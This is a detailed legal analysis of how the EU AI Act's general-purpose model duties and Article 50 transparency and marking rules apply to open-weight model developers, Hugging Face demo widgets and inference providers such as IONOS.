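Parameters are the learned numbers in the weights file. Tokens are the words or pieces of words the model processes in training, and a text counts again each time the developer reuses it. The formula uses 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

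Suppose the start-up has trained two models. One has 7 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

The other has 8 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

An owner cannot classify a model by its parameter count alone. The 7-billion model is just under the threshold and the 8-billion model is at about seven times the threshold, nearly all because of the difference in the amount of training data. The 7-billion model would also have exceeded it if the start-up had trained it on about 2.4 trillion tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²², while one with only 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

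The start-up can check its result against its computing records using the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission assumes that an A100, a common Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it, which puts the threshold at about 185,000 chip-hours. Evaluations and exploratory experiments do not count because they do not directly update the model's parameters.

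The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so the true figure for the 7-billion-parameter model, reported as 8.4 × 10²², could be as high as 1.09 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. The guidelines do not specify what happens when the error range includes the threshold, but the Commission expects developers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general and capable enough. Recital 98 of the Act, on which the Commission relies, describes models as showing significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens seems to fit. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, another law firm's analysis,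 the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²², which this model would have exceeded eight times over. The Commission is unlikely to pursue the start-up over the smaller model because it chose the higher figure, but a court could read the definition differently.

A model that only transcribes speech, only sharpens images or only composes songs is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it.

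### The duties in Articles 53 and 54

If the start-up publishes the 8-billion-parameter model, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. The table lists its duties under Articles 53 and 54. The text of Article 53 is the European Commission's consolidated version, which includes the Omnibus amendments, and the text of Article 54 is from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Duty | What the owner must do | If the model qualifies as open source |
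|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Describe the training, testing and evaluation results, for authorities that ask | Does not apply |
| Information for system builders, Article 53(1)(b) | Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build on it | Does not apply |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies |
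| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary, using the AI Office's template | Applies |
| Cooperation, Article 53(3) | Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary | Applies |
| EU representative, Article 54 | Appoint one before release, if the owner is outside the Union | Does not apply |

The technical documentation is for regulators and need not be public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers details such as the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The owner must also offer system builders a separate document, without waiting for a request. It includes the model's intended tasks, the inputs and outputs it can handle, the tools needed to run it and where the training data came from. The owner must keep both documents up to date.

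The owner of an open model is exempt from informing system builders only if they publish information about the model's architecture and use. In the Commission's view, this includes at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a system. The model's page must therefore still contain much of what the owner would otherwise have to give system builders. Uploading a weights file with an empty page would not meet the condition.

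The copyright duty concerns text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. EU law lets rightsholders reserve their works from it in many cases, and the owner must have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the duty applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, so the start-up cannot avoid it by training in Canada. Publishing the weights does not remove the duty either. The Commission says open models still need both a copyright policy and a data summary because the weights reveal little about what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright.

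The AI Office's template for the summary came out on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Two weeks earlier, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that owners can follow to show that they comply. Owners who do not sign it must show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. For a team of four, following the code's copyright measures is probably simpler than designing and defending a different set.

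Without the exemption, the start-up would also need a representative in the EU with a written mandate. The representative checks that the owner has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation available for ten years after release and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the owner is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A small foreign developer would have to find someone willing to take the role before releasing a model, so this may be the most valuable part of the exemption for the Toronto team.

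Owners of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If they no longer have information about some of the training data, they must disclose and justify the gap in the copyright policy and the summary.

### How an owner loses the open-source exemption

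Many developers call a model open when anyone can download its weights, but the Act asks for more. The licence must allow everyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a need for extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users;
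- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require people to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. Safety restrictions are harder to judge. The Commission rules out almost any limit on use (paragraph 80) but accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate, rest on objective criteria and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights (paragraph 84). A clause against using the model to design weapons would probably meet these conditions, but a ban on every use the developer found offensive probably would not.

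To keep the exemption, the owner must also not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It would lose the exemption if it let academics use the model for free but billed companies, or if it charged for support that the model needed to work. The start-up could still sell optional services, such as a premium version or technical help, as long as the model stayed free and usable without them. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, the EU's category for the smallest firms.

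Hosting also affects this condition. In the Commission's view, a provider charges for its model if it offers the model only on its own site and visitors have to pay or see paid advertisements. The Toronto start-up avoids this by using a free public repository. But under paragraph 87, requiring users to hand over personal data also counts as charging, unless the data is used only for the model's security and brings no commercial gain. The start-up would therefore lose its exemption if its download form collected e-mail addresses for a sales list. The Commission does not address whether the same would apply if the platform, rather than the owner, demanded the data.

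The provider of a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, must meet all the duties in the table, even if the licence is fully open. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the total for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

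### Fines and other powers

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have intentionally or negligently breached its duties, given misleading information, or refused the Commission access to the model.

The article does not include the lower ceiling on fines that applies to small firms when they break the rules on systems. If the start-up has a turnover of €500,000, it could be fined at most €15,000 for breaching the transparency rules with an app, but up to €15 million for failing to publish a training-data summary. The Commission must take proportionality into account, so a fine anywhere near €15 million is implausible for a team of four, but the difference is odd in a law that makes allowances for small businesses elsewhere.

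Technical discussions with the provider are a likelier first step than a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which concerns the most advanced models, describes them as the AI Office's preferred tool. If they fail, the AI Office can demand changes or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

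These powers apply to the model's provider, which in this example is the start-up, not Hugging Face. Companies that build systems on the model can also complain to the AI Office about the start-up. Hugging Face could still remove the model under its own terms, but the AI Act does not make it responsible for the start-up's missing paperwork.

### A model that is not general-purpose

If the 7-billion-parameter model is not general-purpose, Articles 53 and 54 do not apply to it. The start-up then needs no copyright policy or training-data summary under the AI Act, although copyright and data protection law still apply to how it collected and used its data. It also does not need to meet the conditions for the open-source exemption in Article 53, because it has no duties under that article to be exempt from.

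Article 50 also does not apply while the model remains a component, according to paragraph 24 of the European Commission's guidelines on that article. In paragraph 27, the Commission only encourages owners to build marking into their models, because this makes it easier for companies that build systems on them to meet their own duties. If the start-up ignores this and someone turns its model into an app that produces unmarked text, the app's provider is in breach, not the start-up.

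Article 25(4) requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers. The difference between the two models also matters here, because the article's open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. From December 2027, a company that made examination-marking software would need an agreement with the start-up if it used the 8-billion model, but not if it used the 7-billion one.

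### When the owner becomes the provider of a system

If the start-up builds a chat page around either model and publishes it under its own name as a Space, it becomes the provider of an AI system, because it has developed the system and offered it to the public. It must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and that software can detect the generated text as artificial. These duties apply even if the licence is open and use is free. For the 7-billion model, they may be the start-up's first duties under the Act.

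The developer can reach this point without hosting the app anywhere. If it adds a ready-made chat program to the repository with the weights, the download is no longer just a component, and paragraph 24 would not cover the program. A few lines of sample code showing how to load the model are less likely to have this effect, though the Commission does not say how much code turns a component into part of a system.

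Calling the app a research preview does not exempt it either. The Act excludes testing before release and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission does not extend the testing exclusion to trials in real-world conditions, and a research system that people also use for other purposes must comply with Article 50. A public chat page would rarely stay within those limits for long.

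Offering an app can also make the developer responsible for the model's duties, because the Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system in the Union. If the start-up offered a chatbot running the 8-billion-parameter model but kept the weights private, it would have to meet the duties for both the model and the system. It would also lose the open-source exemption, which depends on public weights, and so would need the technical documentation and an EU representative. The model's duties could apply even without a public app, since the Commission also regards a model as on the market when its developer uses it internally for processes essential to a service it provides to others.

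By contrast, the start-up does not become a system provider merely because an unrelated company downloads its model and builds a chatbot. That company may be the chatbot's provider, while the start-up remains the model's provider if the model is general-purpose. The start-up would not have to mark the chatbot's output, although it could make the other company's task easier by building marking into the model. If another company fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model, who provides the new version is a separate question.

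### What Hugging Face tells model owners

Hugging Face presents most of these duties as the developer's in its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), which its staff published with a warning that it is not legal advice. The guide covers open general-purpose models without systemic risk and systems such as chatbots and image generators. According to the guide, these categories should include most of what is public on Hugging Face.

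For open general-purpose models, the guide correctly lists the copyright policy and the training-data summary as the main remaining duties. It recommends checking websites' robots.txt files, where site owners state what automated programs may collect, and points to tools that let creators withdraw their work from training datasets. It also tells developers to check whether the licence they select on Hugging Face fits the Act's definition of open source, so choosing a licence from the platform's menu does not guarantee the exemption.

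The guide is clearest about apps. Its examples of AI systems include programs built with Gradio, Hugging Face's kit for making simple interfaces, and hosted on Spaces. It tells their developers to disclose that users are interacting with AI and to mark generated content, and suggests using Gradio's built-in watermarking. This agrees with the Commission's later reading that the start-up acquires new duties when it adds an interface to its model and publishes the result.

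In other respects the guide is out of date. It appeared seven months before the Commission set the 10²³ threshold, and it gives large language models as an example of general-purpose models without any lower limit. A reader with the 7-billion-parameter model would probably conclude that the copyright and summary duties applied. That mistake is a cautious one, but it could create unnecessary work for a small team. Hugging Face staff have also published a separate guide to general-purpose models, *eu-ai-act-os-guide-gpai*, as a Space.

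The 2024 guide mentions that the Act has different obligations for providers, deployers and distributors, but it does not discuss which of these roles Hugging Face might hold for the apps it runs. It also does not explain who is responsible when a model's page includes a working demo that the model's owner did not build.

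## The demo widget on a model page

When a visitor types "a lighthouse at dusk" into the demo box on an image model's page, up to three parties help make the picture that appears. The owner trained and published the model, Hugging Face designed the box, and an inference company ran the model. The AI Act normally requires somebody to ensure that software can detect such a picture as artificial, but it is unclear which of the three has this duty.

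In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) observed that Hugging Face "offers the user interface but has no control over the model", and suggested that it could be both provider and deployer in some cases. They did not test this suggestion against each part of the definitions. Hugging Face has since changed the widget, so the answer may differ for the current version.

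### How the widget has changed

At the time of the study, Hugging Face switched the widget on by default for public models and supplied the infrastructure. According to *Backend for the hub models executed by widgets*, a thread on the company's forum, the widget used Hugging Face's Inference API and ran on a CPU unless a subscriber paid for GPUs. Owners kept full control of their models and could adjust the widget's settings.

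Model owners could also turn the widget off. BigScience, an open research collaboration, did this for its language model T0pp with a one-line change. *Disable inference widget as we don't host it yet* (TimeRobber, 2022), written by a BigScience member, proposed the change, which took effect in January 2023. An owner who left the widget on therefore had at least a chance to refuse it.

Whether a model's page has a widget now depends on which models the inference companies choose to support. Owners can request support by clicking a button on the page, but they cannot require it. In another forum thread, *Inference Provider*, the owner of a model that classifies sections of contracts said they had got it to work in a Space and on a dedicated server but had found no way to put a widget on its page.

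Hugging Face still designs the widget's interface. According to its instructions, it shows only one widget per model, tries to work out the model's task when the owner has not specified it, and supplies example inputs for most types of widget. It also still runs some of the models, and says that the service behind the old widget continues as HF Inference. A visitor may therefore be using a widget that Hugging Face operates entirely, or one for which it supplies only the interface and the connection to somebody else's server.

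### Does adding an interface make the platform a provider?

The argument for treating Hugging Face as a provider starts from Recital 97, which gives a user interface as an example of a component that turns a model into a system. The widget lets the public use the model, so whoever added the widget has arguably created a system. But a provider must also develop the system or have it developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under its own name or trademark.

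Hugging Face did not develop the model, but Article 50 concerns the system, so the question is who developed the combination of model, server and widget. Hugging Face wrote the widget's code and the rules that attach it to a page, which supports treating it as the developer. However, Recital 97 explains when a model becomes a system, not who counts as having developed it. The same widget also works for hundreds of models and is attached automatically, without anyone at Hugging Face needing to decide what a particular demo is for, so attaching it is a minimal form of development.

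In the European Commission's nearest example, from paragraph 11 of its guidelines on Article 50, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system. Hugging Face's contribution looks smaller in that a widget doesn't change the model. It looks larger in that Hugging Face starts with a file that an ordinary visitor cannot use, whereas the company started with a working system.

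The platform's lack of control over the model does not by itself stop it from being a provider, because the definition of provider does not require control over the weights. Many businesses build image apps on a model that they reach through another company's API. They cannot alter the model either, but Rijsbosch and colleagues classify them as providers because they turn it into a product for the public.

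The market condition is easier to satisfy. The widget is free, but Hugging Face offers it as part of a commercial service, and people in the Union can use it. The weights may have been available for years, but this doesn't change the result, because earlier downloads supplied only a model. Someone first supplies the system when they offer the model and the interface together. Hugging Face could reply that an outside inference company had already placed a complete system on the market and that the widget only gives visitors another way to reach it. This argument holds only if access to a running model without a user interface already counts as a system.

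Hugging Face's best defence is that it does not offer the demo under its own name. A visitor to the page for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from Stability AI, sees the developer's name and will probably regard the widget as a demo of Stability AI's product. Hugging Face's name appears on the site as a shop's name appears over its door, and a shop does not become the manufacturer of everything it sells. The comparison is imperfect, because Hugging Face made the widget and uses the same design across its site, so a court could decide that the demo carries its brand. The definition's grammar also allows the words "under its own name or trademark" to apply only to putting a system into service, in which case the defence would fail.

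A platform can also be a provider. In paragraphs 97 and 126, the European Commission accepts that online platforms designated as very large under the DSA may be the providers of AI systems they integrate into their services, if they meet the ordinary definition of provider. That definition does not depend on size.

### Does the platform use the system?

The suggestion that Hugging Face is also a deployer is weaker. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe deployers as those "deploying AI systems to end-users under their own authority", and treat end-users as a separate group with no duties. On that description, a company that offers an image generator to the public is naturally both provider and deployer. But the Act defines a deployer as whoever *uses* a system under their authority, and offering a tool to other people is not obviously using it.

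The Commission interprets authority as belonging to whoever decides about the system's use. Although Hugging Face chooses to display the widget, the visitor decides what to ask it for, such as a lighthouse, a company logo or a fake photograph of a politician. Paragraph 126 supports this division, because the Commission describes people who use an AI system built into a very large platform as its deployers and the platform as its possible provider. The platform is a deployer when it uses AI for its own professional purposes, such as making marketing pictures.

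Hugging Face would be using the system itself, and so could be a deployer, if it generated sample pictures with a widget to advertise its site. If every demo also counted as Hugging Face's own use because it attracts developers to the business, almost every company that offers an AI product would be a deployer for whatever its customers produced. That would leave little difference between providers and deployers.

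In paragraph 16 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters are not deployers if their role "is limited to disseminating or transmitting" AI content that third parties created. The same applies to those who receive or come across such content without authority over the use of the system that made it. The Commission encourages them to preserve any marks and labels and to help people detect AI content. Under paragraph 17, labelling someone else's content does not by itself make them deployers.

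Paragraph 16 can apply to one part of a model page but not another. If the owner posts a gallery of sample pictures made earlier, Hugging Face only stores and displays them, as a social network does with its users' photographs, so paragraph 16 applies. The live widget beside the gallery creates new pictures when a visitor enters a prompt and a server runs the model. Hugging Face supplies the prompt box and sometimes the server, so its role goes beyond spreading finished content.

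The Commission does not address a host that runs the model. If an outside company runs it, Hugging Face can argue that it merely transmits the result, which brings it closer to paragraph 16 than when all widgets ran on its own infrastructure. But paragraph 16 only explains who is not a *deployer*. A platform it covers could still be the system's provider, as the Commission recognises at the end of paragraph 17.

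### The best case for each answer

The case for making the platform responsible is strongest when a widget runs on HF Inference. Hugging Face then serves the model through its own interface on its own site, while the model's owner has only published a file. A company that downloaded the same model and did the same on its own website would resemble the Commission's basic example of a provider, a business offering an image generator under its own name. The main difference is that the Hugging Face page carries the model owner's name.

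A regulator that chose to pursue the owner would rely on the words "or has developed", which cover someone who gets another party to build a system. In 2025 an owner could leave the widget on, write its example prompts and let the public try the model under the owner's name, so Hugging Face had in effect built the owner a free demo. Even then, leaving a default setting unchanged was a weak form of commissioning. The argument is weaker today because the owner cannot order a widget and, judging by Hugging Face's instructions, cannot remove one either. If the regulator's reading were accepted, an owner could acquire legal duties because a company it had never dealt with started to run its model.

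Shared responsibility makes most sense when the owner also runs the inference server, because the owner then supplies the working model, Hugging Face supplies the interface, and the visitor sees both names. Rijsbosch and colleagues allowed for shared responsibility in their list of systems, where each of the ten Hugging Face entries names the model's owner or the app's builder followed by "&/or HF". One properly marked picture would satisfy both parties' duties. The practical drawback is that each provider might wait for the other to choose a marking method, test it and provide a way to detect the marks.

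The provider may also be an outside inference company, rather than the platform or the owner. The company chooses the model, loads the weights and controls the software that turns a prompt into a picture. On this view, the company offers the system, Hugging Face displays it, and the owner supplied a component. The name is again a problem, since a visitor may notice only the owner's name and Hugging Face's. If the company, too, supplied only a model, there might be no provider at all. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, because nobody would be obliged to mark the output of a public image generator.

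Hugging Face is therefore the most likely provider of a widget that runs on HF Inference. If the widget runs on an outside company's servers, the provider is probably either that company or Hugging Face. A regulator could argue from the interface that it is Hugging Face, but the argument would not be conclusive. An owner who only uploaded the weights is the least likely provider. In either arrangement, the deployer is probably a visitor who uses the demo for work.

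### What Article 50 requires of a demo

Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for a widget:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | The provider | People must know that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | The provider | Software must be able to detect generated text, images, audio and video as artificial |
| Article 50(4) | The deployer | People must be able to see or hear a disclosure that a deepfake is artificial; the same goes for some published text |

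Under Article 50(1), a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction, so the duty can apply to an image box as well as a chat box. The European Commission suggests a plain label near the input field. It does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms of use, a general statement that the website uses AI, or a technical remark that the system uses a language model. The technical remarks on a typical model page would therefore not be enough by themselves.

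The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI use to cases where almost no doubt remains. It accepts the exception for coding assistants available only to professional developers. Hugging Face might argue that anyone on an image model's page knows a machine will make the picture, but a public page is open to children and other people who may understand less about AI. Adding a label beside the box would be easier than arguing over who visits the page.

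Article 50(2) requires both a mark and a means of detecting it, since the public can't use an invisible watermark that only its developer can detect. The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Robustness includes surviving common changes, such as cropping or compression, and deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

The marking duty mainly concerns widgets that write prose or generate images, video or speech. Many models on Hugging Face instead sort text into categories or transcribe speech. A widget that labels a review "positive" produces a single word, which the Commission regards as outside the duty. Transcriptions, translations and source code are also outside it.

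The deepfake rule in Article 50(4) applies later, when somebody uses the output. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If a magazine uses a widget to make a realistic photograph of a real politician at a protest that never took place, the magazine must visibly label the picture as AI-generated. It cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because readers would need a special tool to detect it.

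Lighter disclosure is enough when the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The magazine would therefore have to label an unreviewed news item from a chat widget, but not one that an editor had properly checked.

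### The end of the grace period

The grace period for marking ended on 2 December 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August must now mark their output too, or risk the usual fines for breaching Article 50 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The grace period depended on the system's date, not the model's. For example, an image model published in 2022 might not have had a widget until September 2026, when an inference company began to serve it. If the widget created a new system, the system's provider could not use the grace period and had to mark images from the start. The distinction no longer affects new output, because every generative widget covered by the marking duty must now comply.

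The owner's gallery of sample pictures needs less attention, because the European Commission does not expect anyone to mark or label pictures generated before 2 August. It encourages people to label old deepfakes they hold, but does not expect disproportionate effort.

### The voluntary code of practice

Providers and deployers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The Commission says that it and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. An organisation can sign either section but must accept all the commitments in it.

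For pictures, audio and video that people can spread online, the code generally calls for two layers of marking. One is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content, which the provider must sign digitally so that others can detect tampering. The other is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself. A website may strip metadata from an uploaded picture, but a watermark is harder to remove. A provider can use a single technique if it proves that the technique works at least as well as the two layers.

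Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The code requires one for free-form text of more than 200 tokens, but accepts that it may be less reliable than in very long text. A long answer from a chat widget would therefore need a watermark, but a two-line reply would not.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux image models, had signed both. Hugging Face and Stability AI were not on the list, and neither were Cerebras, Groq and Together, three of the inference companies that work with Hugging Face.

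Their absence does not show that they break the law. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signing is voluntary and that others can comply by different means, though they may face more questions, as with the code for general-purpose models. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance either, although an authority may treat measures taken under the code as a reason to reduce a fine.

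Model owners can also sign the section on marking, even if they provide no system. This gives companies that build on their models some assurance about the marking. But a provider that uses marks built in by the model's owner remains responsible for whether they work. Black Forest Labs' signature therefore would not excuse the provider of a Flux widget whose pictures came out unmarked.

### What the Maastricht study found

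Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators before the marking duty applied, so they measured common practice rather than compliance with it. They found ten systems, mostly through a web search, from companies that used their own models. They took another 30 from the top results in Google's and Apple's app stores. The remaining ten came from Hugging Face. Five were demo widgets, chosen from the most downloaded image models that had them, and five were popular Spaces.

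The researchers generated at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused. They then read the systems' documentation and any available code, inspected the images' metadata and ran the detection tools they could obtain. These included tools for Google's watermark, for an open-source watermark used by Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, and for C2PA, an industry standard for signed information about a file's origin.

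The results by type of system, counted from the study's full list, were:

| Type of system | Tested | Always marked | Sometimes marked | Automatic visible label | Optional or free-tier label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hugging Face widget | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face Space | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
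| App offering others' models under its own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The headline figure of 19 systems (38%) with machine-readable marking includes five that marked only some of their pictures. The other 14 (28%) marked every picture in the test. Only four systems (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Counting systems that made the label optional or removed it for paying customers brings the total to nine (18%).

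Many of the marks were also fragile. Twelve systems used metadata, and six of those had no other kind of mark. Five of the twelve used C2PA. The researchers found invisible watermarks in eight systems.

None of the five widgets marked its pictures, but two of the five Spaces did at least sometimes. The widget result is the most relevant one here, but also one of the least certain. The researchers checked only a few pictures from each system and could have missed any watermark they had no detector for. Some sites had no download button, and saving a picture another way may have removed its metadata. The researchers also did not choose the 50 systems at random, so 38% is not an estimate for all image generators.

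The figures for visible labels are less useful for judging whether providers met their legal duties. The deployer must label a deepfake and may add the label before publishing the picture, so a provider whose generator adds none is not necessarily in breach. The researchers also did not decide whether each test picture met the Act's definition of a deepfake.

The widget result is harder to apply today because Hugging Face has moved to outside inference companies and because the marking duty gives providers a reason to change their software. The study is good evidence that a popular model's widget could lack marks in 2025, but it cannot show whether the widgets on the same pages comply in December 2026.

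### Who can mark the picture

According to the study's list, Stability AI's own app, DreamStudio, put an invisible watermark in its pictures, but the widgets for two of the company's models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, did not. This is probably because the watermark was not part of the weights. The open-source tool adds its mark after the model has generated the picture, so a server that runs the same weights without that tool produces an unmarked picture.

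An owner can avoid this by building the watermark into the model. Stable Signature, a method Meta helped develop, adjusts the part of an image generator that produces the final image so that everything it makes carries the watermark. The watermark then appears wherever the weights are run, including on an inference company's server. Someone with a copy of the weights can still try to remove it by retraining or replacing that part, but this takes deliberate effort.

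Another method hides a pattern in the noise that the model turns into an image. The pattern influences the whole image, and a matching detector can recover it later. But the software that runs the model usually supplies the noise, so the model's owner cannot be sure that an inference company will use the right pattern. This kind of watermark works best when the same company develops and runs the model.

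The first draft of the code suggested that models with public weights carry marks added during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version also recommends building watermarks into models, as the law firm PLMJ notes in its summary, but does not require it.

The platform can apply both layers of marking that the code describes to images without controlling the model or changing its weights. When Hugging Face routes a request, the finished image passes through its systems on the way to the visitor, and Hugging Face could add signed metadata and an invisible watermark at that point. The inference company could also add both before sending the image.

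Text from a chat widget is harder to mark. Plain text can't carry metadata, and common watermarking methods work by slightly favouring certain words while the model writes, which only someone who controls the model or the software running it can do. If Hugging Face counted as the provider of a chat widget on an outside company's server, it would need that company to apply the watermark and would also have to make a detector available. Hugging Face could make watermarking a condition of appearing in the widget, and stop showing widgets from companies that refused.

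## Serverless inference: a company that accepts provider status and a platform that routes requests

A developer who wants to use an open model in an app without running a server can send requests to a company that already runs the model. It is unsettled whether such a company supplies a model or an AI system, and the answer determines whether it must mark the model's output. IONOS, a German cloud company, accepts that it is the provider of an AI system. Hugging Face routes such requests to other companies' servers, and its documentation on routing, billing and security does not mention the AI Act.

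### What IONOS accepts

IONOS sells access to AI models through its AI Model Hub. According to IONOS, the catalogue includes language models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, an image generator and a tool that reads text in scanned documents. It also includes a model that sorts search results and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Customers pay per token, or per picture for the image generator, and IONOS promises 99.9% uptime. According to IONOS's *Data Handling*, the company runs these openly available models only in its own German data centres.

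IONOS's *European Union AI Act* assigns roles to three parties. The developers who published the general-purpose models are their providers and have the duties in Article 53. IONOS says it is the provider of the AI system because it runs the models on infrastructure that it operates and offers the service "under our own name through our own API". It accepts this role for every model in the catalogue, whether or not it has changed the model. The customer is a deployer and may also become the provider of its own system.

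These reasons strongly support two parts of the definition of provider, the supply to the market and the use of one's own name. They give less support on development, because IONOS did not train the models. IONOS must mean that it developed the combination of model, server and interface, which is plausible because it selected the models, set up the machines and built the API. The name was the weak point in the argument that Hugging Face is the provider of its demo widgets, but it is not a problem for IONOS, which sells the whole service under its own brand.

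A company's view of its own role does not bind an authority or a court. IONOS also has a commercial reason to present itself as a compliant European supplier. Still, it has accepted a costly duty that it could have disputed. Its documentation shows what that duty involves for a company that runs other people's models.

IONOS states that it has marked the hub's output since 1 December 2026, the day before the grace period ended, although a note at the top of the document describes the measures as work in progress. It adds an invisible statistical watermark to text as the model generates it. It gives images an invisible watermark and a signed C2PA record, which names the model but not the customer or the prompt. The marking covers all text and image models, with some listed exceptions, and customers cannot turn it off. It also covers translations and code, which the European Commission places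 outside the duty. IONOS warns that its results may now differ slightly from those of the same model elsewhere, and that editing can weaken or remove the marks.

Detection is the weaker part of the arrangement. Anyone can check the C2PA record of an unaltered picture with standard tools, but only IONOS can check its text watermark. Public authorities, newsrooms, researchers and similar organisations can ask its support staff for a check. The European Commission expects providers to make detection available to the people who may be exposed to the content (paragraph 75 of its guidelines on Article 50), but IONOS's examples do not include ordinary readers. Paragraph 76 allows a provider to use its own detector while no industry standard exists for watermarks, provided that it works with other providers' detectors. A request to a support desk does not seem to meet that condition.

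### What IONOS leaves to its customers

IONOS tells customers that they remain responsible for three other transparency duties when they build or run an application. Customers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, inform people when an emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation system is analysing them, and label deepfakes and certain published texts.

IONOS lists all three as obligations of a deployer, but the first belongs to the provider of a system that interacts directly with people. The division still works in most cases, because the hub exchanges data with a customer's software and the customer's chatbot talks to people. As the chatbot's provider, the customer therefore has to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system.

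IONOS leaves more responsibilities to customers with high-risk applications, which it says include employment, credit and education. They remain responsible for the quality of the data they send and for checking it for bias. They must design their own procedures for human approval. They must also record requests and responses with their own software, because IONOS offers no ready-made logging template for the Act. IONOS links to each developer's published documentation but does not verify that it is complete.

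A developer that keeps control of its model can mark the outputs itself, even when customers use the model through a large cloud catalogue. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported Claude models carry Anthropic's watermark when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The owner of an open model cannot arrange this as easily, because IONOS or any other company can run the weights with software of its choice.

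### One request through Hugging Face's router

Suppose a developer in Milan has an app that summarises news articles with gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI. The app uses Hugging Face's router with the standard settings. Hugging Face describes its service as a "unified proxy layer" between the app and the inference companies. One request takes this course:

1. The app sends the article, the model's name and a Hugging Face access token to the router.
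2. The router selects the available company that produces the most tokens per second for that model.
3. It forwards the request to that company's server. If the developer has stored a key from the company, Hugging Face substitutes it for its own token.
4. The inference company runs the model and returns the summary with a request number.
5. The summary passes back through Hugging Face to the app. Hugging Face stores neither the article nor the summary.
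6. Hugging Face asks the company what the request cost and charges the developer the same amount.

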